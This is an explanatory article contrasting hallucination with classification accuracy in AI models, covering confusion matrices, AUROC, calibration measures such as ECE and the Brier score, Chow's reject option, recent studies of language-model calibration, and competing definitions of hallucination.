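# Hallucination and classification accuracy: two different measures of error in AI models

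## Classifiers, generators and the mistakes each can make

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. A generative model produces new content, such as a paragraph, a photograph or a stretch of speech. Both make mistakes, which researchers count with different measures. Accuracy is the share of all cases or questions that a model answers correctly, so an unanswered question counts as not correct. Hallucination is specific content, presented as fact, that is false or that the reference does not support. The reference is whatever someone checks the output against, such as the world, a source document or an answer key. Researchers still disagree about how broadly to define hallucination.

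### What a classifier takes in and returns

A classifier takes an input *x* and returns one class from a set *Y* that its designers fixed beforehand (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). A spam filter has two classes, spam and not spam, while a program that identifies the language of a text has one class for each language it covers. Classifiers are usually built with supervised learning, in which people attach the correct labels to many examples and an algorithm adjusts the model so that its labels match theirs more closely.

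The textbook works through a small case, a film review that calls the writing second-rate and the cast great. The model reduces the review to six numbers, among them a count of positive words (three), a count of negative words (two) and the logarithm of the review's length. It multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds the results, plus a constant, to get 0.833. A function called the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns that sum into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Since 0.70 is above 0.5, the model returns "positive". (Whether reviews scored at 0.70 really turn out positive about 70% of the time is a question of calibration, which is separate from accuracy.)

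If the reviewer in fact hated the film, the classifier has chosen the wrong label. With only two labels to choose from, it can't make any other error, such as crediting the film to the wrong director.

### What a generative model does

Google's *Background*, a teaching page on generative models, contrasts a program that can tell a dog from a cat with one that can make new, realistic photographs of animals. The first is a discriminative model, which captures p(Y | X), the probability of a label given the input. A generative model has the harder task of capturing the probability of the data, p(X), or of data and labels together, p(X, Y). A model that separates sailboats from everything else may need only a few tell-tale patterns, while a model that draws sailboats also has to learn that boats tend to be near water.

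Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are generative models of text. In a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces a special end marker. On its own, this loop has no step that checks the text against facts about the world.

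Each step of text generation is itself a classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class, according to the 2025 draft of the textbook. A text generator is therefore a classifier run repeatedly. But the "correct" class during training is just the word that came next in a document, and a few dozen choices from a fixed vocabulary can produce more possible sentences than anyone could list.

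### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model. In this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in billions of words of text, mostly from the web. After each wrong prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more probable. The model learns grammar this way, and also facts, since predicting the word after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires something like knowing who wrote it.

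A base model continues text, so it may not answer a request. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, for an explanation of gravity. Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. It includes instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions with good responses; preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses where people or another model preferred one; and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

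Developers often intend post-training to reduce hallucination, but the material they use can include false statements. In one preference pair reproduced in the same textbook, the preferred response defines malaria correctly and the rejected one is "I don't know what malaria is". In another, the preferred response to a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie makes a false claim about what Americans call bottled food. Jurafsky and Martin remark that many preferred answers are not very good, but that the method still seems to help as long as they are better than the rejected ones.

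### One birthday, two questions

Suppose a private person's birthday appears nowhere in a model's training data. Someone could ask the model "Is this person's birthday 4 January?" or "When is this person's birthday?" Both questions concern the same fact, but the first has only two possible answers. The second has 365, leaving out 29 February, and the model can also decline to answer it.

A model that knows nothing about anyone's birthday can get very different accuracy scores depending on how it is tested. Suppose birthdays fall evenly over the year and a tester asks a classifier whether each person was born on a particular date. If the classifier always answers "no", it is right for 364 people in 365, an accuracy of 99.7%. If the tester balances the questions so that half the true answers are "yes", the same classifier's accuracy drops to 50%. A model that has to name the date and guesses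 at random is right about 0.3% of the time.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 an open question, the date of Adam Kalai's own birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Each date was a specific falsehood that the model supplied itself, and so a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word.

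The two kinds of error overlap somewhat, because a wrong "yes" to the first question would also be a false statement about a real person, though the questioner would have supplied the date. The two tasks are also related, because a model that produces a date has in effect accepted that date over all the others. This is why Kalai and colleagues consider producing a valid answer harder, in a sense, than judging whether a given answer is valid.

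### Where the two tasks differ

The birthday case is unusual because even its open question has a short list of possible answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one possibility, DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong. No one could have listed these mistakes in advance, whereas a classifier's designer can list every mistake it could make before running it.

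Claude's answer expanded the letters, but it also described the fund as closed-end and said that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. A classifier returns one label per input, which a tester marks right or wrong, but a generated answer may contain many claims. In their 2025 work, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it returned a title, a university and a year. Any or all of those three claims could be wrong, so whoever scores such an answer has to decide whether to count answers or claims. That choice can change the error rate a good deal.

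A labelled test set comes with an answer key, which may contain mistakes but is the same for every model. With generated text, the tester often has to choose what to check it against. Jurafsky and Martin note that a sentence has more than one correct translation and that there is no single correct conversation. A summary can be checked against either its source or the facts, and the results may differ. If a news article gives the wrong year for a treaty and the model's summary gives the right one, the summary is correct but unsupported by the article. Whether the year counts as an error depends on whether the tester chose to check it against the article or the facts.

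The tasks also differ in whether a model can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. A yes-or-no classifier can't abstain unless its designer adds that option, for instance by withholding the label when neither label's probability reaches a threshold. A language model writing freely can always produce the words "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues treat as a valid response, not an error. A model that gives this response to every question therefore never hallucinates, but its accuracy is zero on any set of questions with real answers, so neither measure is very useful alone.

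Tests also differ in whether they let a model answer "I don't know". According to the same 2026 paper, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two well-known multiple-choice tests for language models, do not offer that option. In BBQ, a test for social bias, it is the listed correct answer to many questions. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim both running from a bombing and asks which of them probably planted the bomb.

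### The same model can do both

Accuracy can be measured for language models as well as for spam filters, because people regularly use language models as classifiers. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) describes how this works for a benchmark (a standard test) that exists in several versions. In the generative version, the model receives a question and writes an answer. In the multiple-choice version, it receives the question with a set of options, and the test program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. The model writes nothing in the multiple-choice version, so it cannot make anything up.

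Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally define the difference between generating an answer and choosing one. Each question *Q* has a set of correct answers, which is usually large because a fact can be worded in many ways. Generation means producing any member of that set from *Q* alone. In multiple choice, the model receives *Q*, one correct answer and several wrong ones, and must tell the correct answer from the wrong ones. In one example from MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V3 picks the right option but writes a wrong answer when it isn't shown the options.

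Chandak and colleagues tested how far separation alone can go by training a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where chance is 50%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. They note that these results don't prove that models take such shortcuts when they do see the question. But the results do show that a model can get a substantial part of a multiple-choice score without seeing the questions.

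*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, avoids multiple choice for a related reason. Its developers took low-scoring answers that models had written freely and offered them back as options alongside the correct answer. Every reasoning model they tried (a model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering) could reject its own wrong answers. Research from 2024 had suggested instead that models generate better than they understand, and the developers suggest that reasoning models may have changed this. Either way, a score for recognising answers is a poor measure of the ability to produce them, and vice versa.

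A chatbot may answer a yes-or-no question with more than a yes or no. In response to the first birthday question, for example, it may write, "No, she was born on 12 March." The "no" can be correct even if the date is invented, and a tester who records only the first word will mark the answer as accurate.

### Two meanings of "discriminative accuracy"

The phrase "discriminative accuracy" needs some care, because it has two senses and neither one measures how often a model invents things.

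In the first sense, it is the accuracy of a discriminative model. The term comes from a distinction between ways of building classifiers. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, by Ng and Jordan, examines this distinction by comparing two standard methods. Logistic regression, the method in the film-review example, is discriminative because it estimates the probability of each label directly from the input. Naive Bayes is generative, since it learns what the inputs in each class look like and how common each class is, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. Ng and Jordan showed that the discriminative method ends up with the lower error given enough training data, but that the generative method can approach its own, higher final error with far fewer examples. In this older usage, a spam filter built with naive Bayes is a "generative" model, even though it only returns "spam" or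 "not spam".

In the second sense, which is common in medical statistics, discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to people who have a condition than to people who don't. Only the order of the scores matters. A test that assigns a risk of 0.4 to every ill patient and 0.2 to every healthy one therefore discriminates perfectly. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels everybody healthy. If one patient in ten is ill, it misses every case and its accuracy is 90%. Moving the cut-off to 0.3 raises the accuracy to 100% without changing the scores.

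## How classification accuracy and calibration are measured

Suppose two models read scans from 100 people, ten of whom have a disease. Both models use a 50% cut-off to turn a probability into a label. Model A gives every scan a 10% chance of showing the disease, so it labels everyone healthy. Model B labels ten scans "diseased" and is right about eight of them, so it raises two false alarms and misses two ill people. It assigns 99.9% confidence to each of its 100 labels.

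Model B is much better at finding the disease, but Model A's probabilities are more believable. No single measure shows both, so researchers use several.

### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often each true label coincides with each predicted one. These are the counts for the two models:

| | A: "diseased" | A: "healthy" | B: "diseased" | B: "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ill people | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
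| 90 healthy people | 0 | 90 | 2 | 88 |

An ill person whom the model labels diseased is a true positive (TP), and one it labels healthy is a false negative (FN). A healthy person is a true negative (TN) if the model gets the label right and a false positive (FP) if it doesn't. Three measures come straight from these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all verdicts that are right.
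- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of ill people the model finds.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy people it clears.

Model A has an accuracy of 90% and Model B 96%, a small gap given that A finds none of the ten ill people and B finds eight. The difference is obvious in their sensitivity, which is 0% for A and 80% for B. A's specificity is 100%, against 97.8% for B, because A never classifies anyone as ill and so raises no false alarms.

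As in the birthday example, accuracy also depends on how common each label is. If half of the 100 people were ill and B kept its sensitivity and specificity, its accuracy would fall from 96% to 89%.

### Area under the ROC curve

Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5%, Model A would label everybody diseased, so its sensitivity would rise from 0% to 100% and its accuracy would fall to 10%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number.

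AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with a tie counting as half. The example has 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. Model A ties on all of them and gets 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. Model B scores the ill person higher in 704 pairs, ties in 192 and gets the order wrong in four, so its AUROC is (704 + 96) / 900, or about 0.89.

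AUROC measures discrimination, so overconfidence does not affect it. If Model B gave its flagged scans a 51% chance of disease and the rest 49%, instead of 99.9% and 0.1%, its AUROC would still be 0.89.

Studies of language models often use AUROC differently, pairing a right answer with a wrong one and measuring how often the model gave the right answer more confidence. Model B scores only 0.5 on this version because it gives the same 99.9% confidence to its 96 right verdicts and its four wrong ones. It can tell ill people from healthy people, but its confidence doesn't help identify which of its verdicts are wrong.

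### Calibration and Dawid's weather forecaster

The standard example of calibration is a weather forecaster. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who assigns probabilities to a series of events, such as rain each day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues applied the same condition to classifiers, so that among predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. They wrote this as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = *p*) = *p*, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and P̂ is the model's confidence.

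Model A is calibrated, since it gives each of 100 people a 10% chance of disease and ten of them are ill. Model B's stated confidence implies an error rate of one in 1,000 verdicts, but it gets four in 100 wrong, which is forty times that rate.

A forecaster in a place where it rains on 10% of days could be calibrated by forecasting a 10% chance of rain every day. These forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Calibration is a property of a whole series of forecasts, so a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about a particular day.

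Dawid's main result concerned what forecasters can expect of themselves. He proved that a coherent Bayesian, meaning someone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability and who updates them by Bayes' rule, expects to be well calibrated. He thought this damaging to the theory of coherence, because even a forecaster with badly mistaken ideas about the weather has to expect it. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, pointed out that the result relies on feedback. A forecaster who learns every earlier outcome before making the next forecast always expects to be calibrated, but one who doesn't learn them expects it only under further conditions. (A language model working through a set of test questions usually gets no feedback between them.)

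Forecasters who expect to be calibrated may not be. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no set of starting beliefs guarantees calibration. For example, if it rained on exactly those days when the forecast was below 50%, every forecast of 30% would precede rain, whatever method the forecaster used. A model's calibration therefore has to be checked against outcomes, and the result may differ for a different set of cases.

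### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

In practice, few predictions share exactly the same probability, so researchers sort them into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A chart of these pairs is a reliability diagram, in which a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

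ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of those that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Model A predicts a 10% chance of disease, which means 90% confidence in the verdict "healthy", and 90% of its verdicts are right, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.999 − 0.96 = 0.039.

The ECE depends partly on how the researcher divides confidence scores into bins. Suppose a model is always right when it gives 82% confidence and right 70% of the time when it gives 88%. If the two groups of answers are equally large and share a bin, average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, and the ECE is zero. If they fall into separate bins, the ECE is 0.18. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of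 bins.

A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the language-model version of Model A. This model assigns every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so its ECE is zero.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened:

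Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of disease and yᵢ is 1 if the person is ill and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. Model A scores 0.090, since each ill person adds 0.81 to the sum and each healthy person adds 0.01. Model B scores 0.040, since its four errors each add almost 1 and its 96 correct classifications add almost nothing.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is *q* and announces *p*. The expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they announce 70% and 0.30 if they announce 100%.

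Squaring the distance is essential because using the plain distance as the penalty would reward exaggeration. If the chance of disease is 70%, the average penalty would be 0.42 for announcing 70% but only 0.30 for announcing 100%. Accuracy doesn't reward honest probabilities either, since it treats a 51% "diseased" and a 99.9% "diseased" as the same verdict.

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Classifiers are usually trained to minimise it. The Brier penalty for a single error is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. Model B also does better than Model A on this rule, scoring 0.28 against A's 0.33. If B had given 99.99% confidence instead of 99.9%, it would have scored 0.37 and done worse than A, with the same 96 correct labels.

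Model B's probabilities are easy to repair once the outcomes are known. Eight of the ten people it flagged were ill, and two of the 90 it cleared, so it could give the first group an 80% chance of disease and the second 2.2%. The repaired model appears in the last column here:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 96% | 96% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% | 80% |
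| Specificity | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| AUROC (ill against healthy) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.039 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.036 |

Recalibration lowers Model B's Brier score by only about a tenth. The rest of the score comes from how imperfectly the model separates ill people from healthy ones. All of Model A's score comes from this source, so adjusting its single probability cannot reduce it. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, because a model can also get one by being right most of the time.

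### Chow's reject option

A classifier with a reject option can decline to label a case, as a radiologist who is unsure about a scan can ask for a second opinion. In 1970 C. K. Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition, worked out the best rule for when to reject. An error carries a penalty of 1, a rejection *d* and a correct label 0. If the most probable label has probability *p*, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should answer when *p* is at least 1 − *d* and reject the case otherwise. If the probabilities are right, no other rule makes fewer errors while rejecting the same share of cases.

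A model's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and normally lowers the error rate on attempts, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of cases the model tried to answer. At a threshold of 90%, the model gets about one in ten of the next cases it would reject wrong, so raising the threshold slightly gives up about nine correct answers for each error avoided.

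If referring a scan to a radiologist costs a tenth as much as an error, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. The recalibrated Model B is only 80% confident about the ten scans it flagged, so it refers them. It answers the other 90 with 97.8% confidence and makes two errors. Coverage falls from 100% to 90%, and the error rate on attempts falls from 4% to 2.2%. The total cost falls from 4 to 3, counting each error as 1 and each referral as 0.1. Accuracy also falls, from 96% to 88%, because an unanswered case counts as not correct. If a referral cost 0.3, the threshold would be 70% and the model should answer every case.

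The original Model B would refer no scans at either price, because it is 99.9% confident about every one. Chow's rule requires calibrated probabilities to set the threshold, and confidence that varies from case to case. Model A's probabilities are calibrated, but its confidence is the same for every scan, so it can only answer all of them or refer all of them.

The accuracy-rejection curve, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list among the standard tools, shows how much accuracy on the remaining cases improves as a model abstains on its least confident predictions. The curve depends only on how the model ranks cases by confidence. A hospital can use it to check whether the model makes most of its errors on the cases it is least confident about, but the hospital also needs calibrated confidence scores to choose a threshold based on how harmful an error is compared with an abstention.

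Confidence prevents errors only if something acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can have a good calibration score and still produce many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it writes. (Chow's comparison of costs also lies behind proposals to penalise wrong answers in tests of language models.)

### From image classifiers to GPT-4

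Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. They compared LeNet, a small, older network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

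"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" found that deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, but did not claim to have proved why. Its proposed explanation is that a network that already labels almost every training image correctly can still improve its logarithmic score on those images by becoming more confident. During one phase of a training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on test images got worse, so the network was learning to choose better labels but its probabilities were getting less accurate.

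The recommended remedy, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's raw score for each label by one number, T, before the scores are converted to probabilities. The researcher picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out examples. For Model B, a T of about 2.17 would turn every 99.9% into 96%. The labels stay in the same order, so the classifier's verdicts and accuracy don't change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

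The method assumes that the held-out examples resemble the cases the model will be used on later. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) offers some reassurance about cases that differ. Among the image models it covers, those best calibrated on familiar data were also best calibrated on a range of unfamiliar data.

Language models complicate calibration because post-training changes their probabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted calibration before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this as a general pattern in which instruction tuning and training on human preferences harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

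GPT-4 was less well calibrated than its base model, but better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

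### Calibration in models from 2025 and 2026

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues extended the comparison to answers that models write freely. They sampled many answers to each question and had another language model shorten each one, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the most common answer as the prediction and its share of the samples as the confidence. This method measures confidence calibration, which differs from generative calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives to groups of outputs and how often those groups occur in the training distribution.

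Researchers tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step before answering were not. The researchers theorize that pretraining removes any miscalibration that is easy for the model to correct. To correct it, the model must in effect estimate how likely it is to give a particular answer, such as "Paris", before it writes the first word. It often can't do this if the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

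Most people use post-trained models, and the simplest way to measure such a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their analysis in advance. On average, the models gave 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, so the nine-point gap depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

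To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to give the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance, based on life tables, was 9.6%. Within 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much less than the true chance did. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

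ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly gives 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best reported score, 0.103.

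These results lead ffrench-Constant and colleagues to conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. A tied Brier score of 0.103 is weak evidence for that. Their human volunteer's results are stronger evidence, because the volunteer was less accurate than Gemini (70.5% against 82.7%) but had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105. Higher accuracy itself lowers the Brier score, so the volunteer's confidence must have been more informative than Gemini's.

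The gap was much larger in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unresolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed problems that were already solved or had faulty statements, leaving 87. The model's average estimate of its chances was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its ECE was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by giving every problem a 50% chance.

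The model ranked the problems better than it estimated its chances of settling them. AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a conjecture the model settled had received a higher estimate than one it didn't about 71% of the time. It settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many proofs would result. With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. The model also picked problems it rated above 50%, which favours ones it had overrated, so the gap between its estimates and its success rate might be smaller on a list chosen by someone else.

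Model developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration measurements. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed some measurements.

### HalluScan: good calibration, poor detection

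A hallucination detector is itself a classifier. It scores how likely a language model's answer is to be a hallucination. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each, using questions from three existing tests.

The detector with the best calibration used semantic entropy. It samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread of meanings as a sign of possible hallucination. Its ECE was 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance at distinguishing hallucinations from correct answers. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.688, asked the model to rate its own answer and had an ECE of 0.390.

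According to Cherif's figures, about 56% of Model A's 600 answers were hallucinations. A detector that gave every answer a 56% chance of being a hallucination would have an ECE of almost zero, but its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 because its scores would not distinguish hallucinations from other answers.

Even the AUROC of 0.527 overstates how well semantic entropy detected hallucinations. In its original form, the detector gave slightly higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinations, apparently because these small models tended to repeat the same misconception and to vary their wording when they were right. Cherif therefore reversed the scores of this detector and two others before reporting results. Without the reversal, the AUROC would have been 0.473. Someone using the detector on new answers would need labelled examples to know whether a high score indicates a hallucination or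 a correct answer. The results may also not carry over to larger models, which Cherif did not test.

### A fixed set of labels and one agreed answer

The scan example has two labels, and someone has established which one is correct for each of the 100 people. Every formula above relies on both facts. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC need the model's confidence as a number and a judgment of right or wrong for each case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most current benchmarks already supply what these measures need, because they use multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics or code. They say researchers have not yet settled how to define either confidence or correctness for open-ended writing.

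Nakkiran and colleagues handle free text by converting it into a fixed set of labels. This works for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where each answer reduces to one city. A page-long biography is harder to reduce to one label, because two versions can agree on the birthplace and disagree on the career.

Even on short questions, some responses are hard to score. Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with words like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their plan had no rule for scoring them. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a randomly chosen option with 25% confidence. Both choices are reasonable, but neither study's main figures directly show how often a model declined to commit to an answer.

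Checking a model's answers against an answer key can also miss false statements that the key doesn't contradict. Cherif acknowledges this limitation in his labels, which came from an automatic comparison with each test's key.

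## What counts as a hallucination

Suppose a newspaper article says that a bridge, opened in 1932, will close for repairs. The bridge is made of steel, but the article doesn't mention that. Four language models read the article. One writes a summary that says "the steel bridge" will close. The other three answer a question about when the bridge opened. One replies "1935", another "I am not sure, but I think 1935", and the last "I don't know".

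Almost any researcher would call the unhedged answer "1935" a hallucination. Whether the other responses count depends on the definition. Some researchers use the word for text that is unfaithful to a source, some for text that is false about the world, and others only for falsehoods stated with confidence.

### Unfaithful to a source

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" in a more positive sense, to describe programs adding plausible detail to sharpen a blurry image. For text, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give the standard definition as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. Machine translation researchers mostly reserve the word for a more extreme failure, in which the translation has no connection to the original sentence.

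Research on summaries uses a stricter test. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts as a hallucination any part of a summary that the source document doesn't state or imply, even if it is true, so "steel" would count.

In one study, people compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles with the articles themselves. The checkers unanimously found unsupported material in 73% to 79% of the summaries from four computer systems, and in 77% of those by BBC journalists. The journalists probably hadn't made things up, because their sentences were the articles' introductions, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. One journalist's sentence correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the year appeared nowhere in the article's text.

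Maynez and colleagues therefore separate faithfulness, or agreement with the source, from factuality, or agreement with the facts. In a second round, checkers used Wikipedia and Google to find out whether the systems' unfaithful summaries were true. Few were; again counting only unanimous judgments, between 2.6% and 7.8% of each system's summaries were unfaithful but true. The researchers presumed that the journalists' sentences were true and didn't check them. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this.

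A source-based definition can include some surprising cases. Ji and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model recites someone's real email address from its training data, because the address isn't in the source.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic types

Researchers often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they don't all define the terms the same way. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. Ji and colleagues classify them by how the output relates to the source. For them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one is a statement the source neither supports nor contradicts. By this definition, if a source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary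 gives 2021, the error is intrinsic.

The same error can be intrinsic under one definition and extrinsic under the other. One system in the BBC study renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel". Maynez and colleagues call this extrinsic because the name Nigel came from outside the article, but Ji and colleagues' definition would make it intrinsic because it contradicts the article. Another system described Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, as a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues call this intrinsic because the system recombined terms from the article, but Ji and colleagues' definition would make it extrinsic because the article doesn't say whether Khan had ever been mayor.

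Kalai and colleagues use the terms in another way. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3 miscounting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", because the prompt itself contains the answer. They describe extrinsic hallucinations as ones that contradict the training data or reality. By contrast, an extrinsic hallucination in Ji and colleagues' sense may be true, so readers can't interpret a reported rate of extrinsic hallucination without knowing which definition was used.

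### False about the world

Chatbots often answer questions without any source document, and "hallucination" has come to cover statements that are simply false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster, which defines a hallucination as a plausible but false or misleading response from an AI algorithm. By this definition, the flat "1935" is a hallucination and "steel" isn't. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) keeps both ideas by labeling factual and non-factual hallucinations separately.

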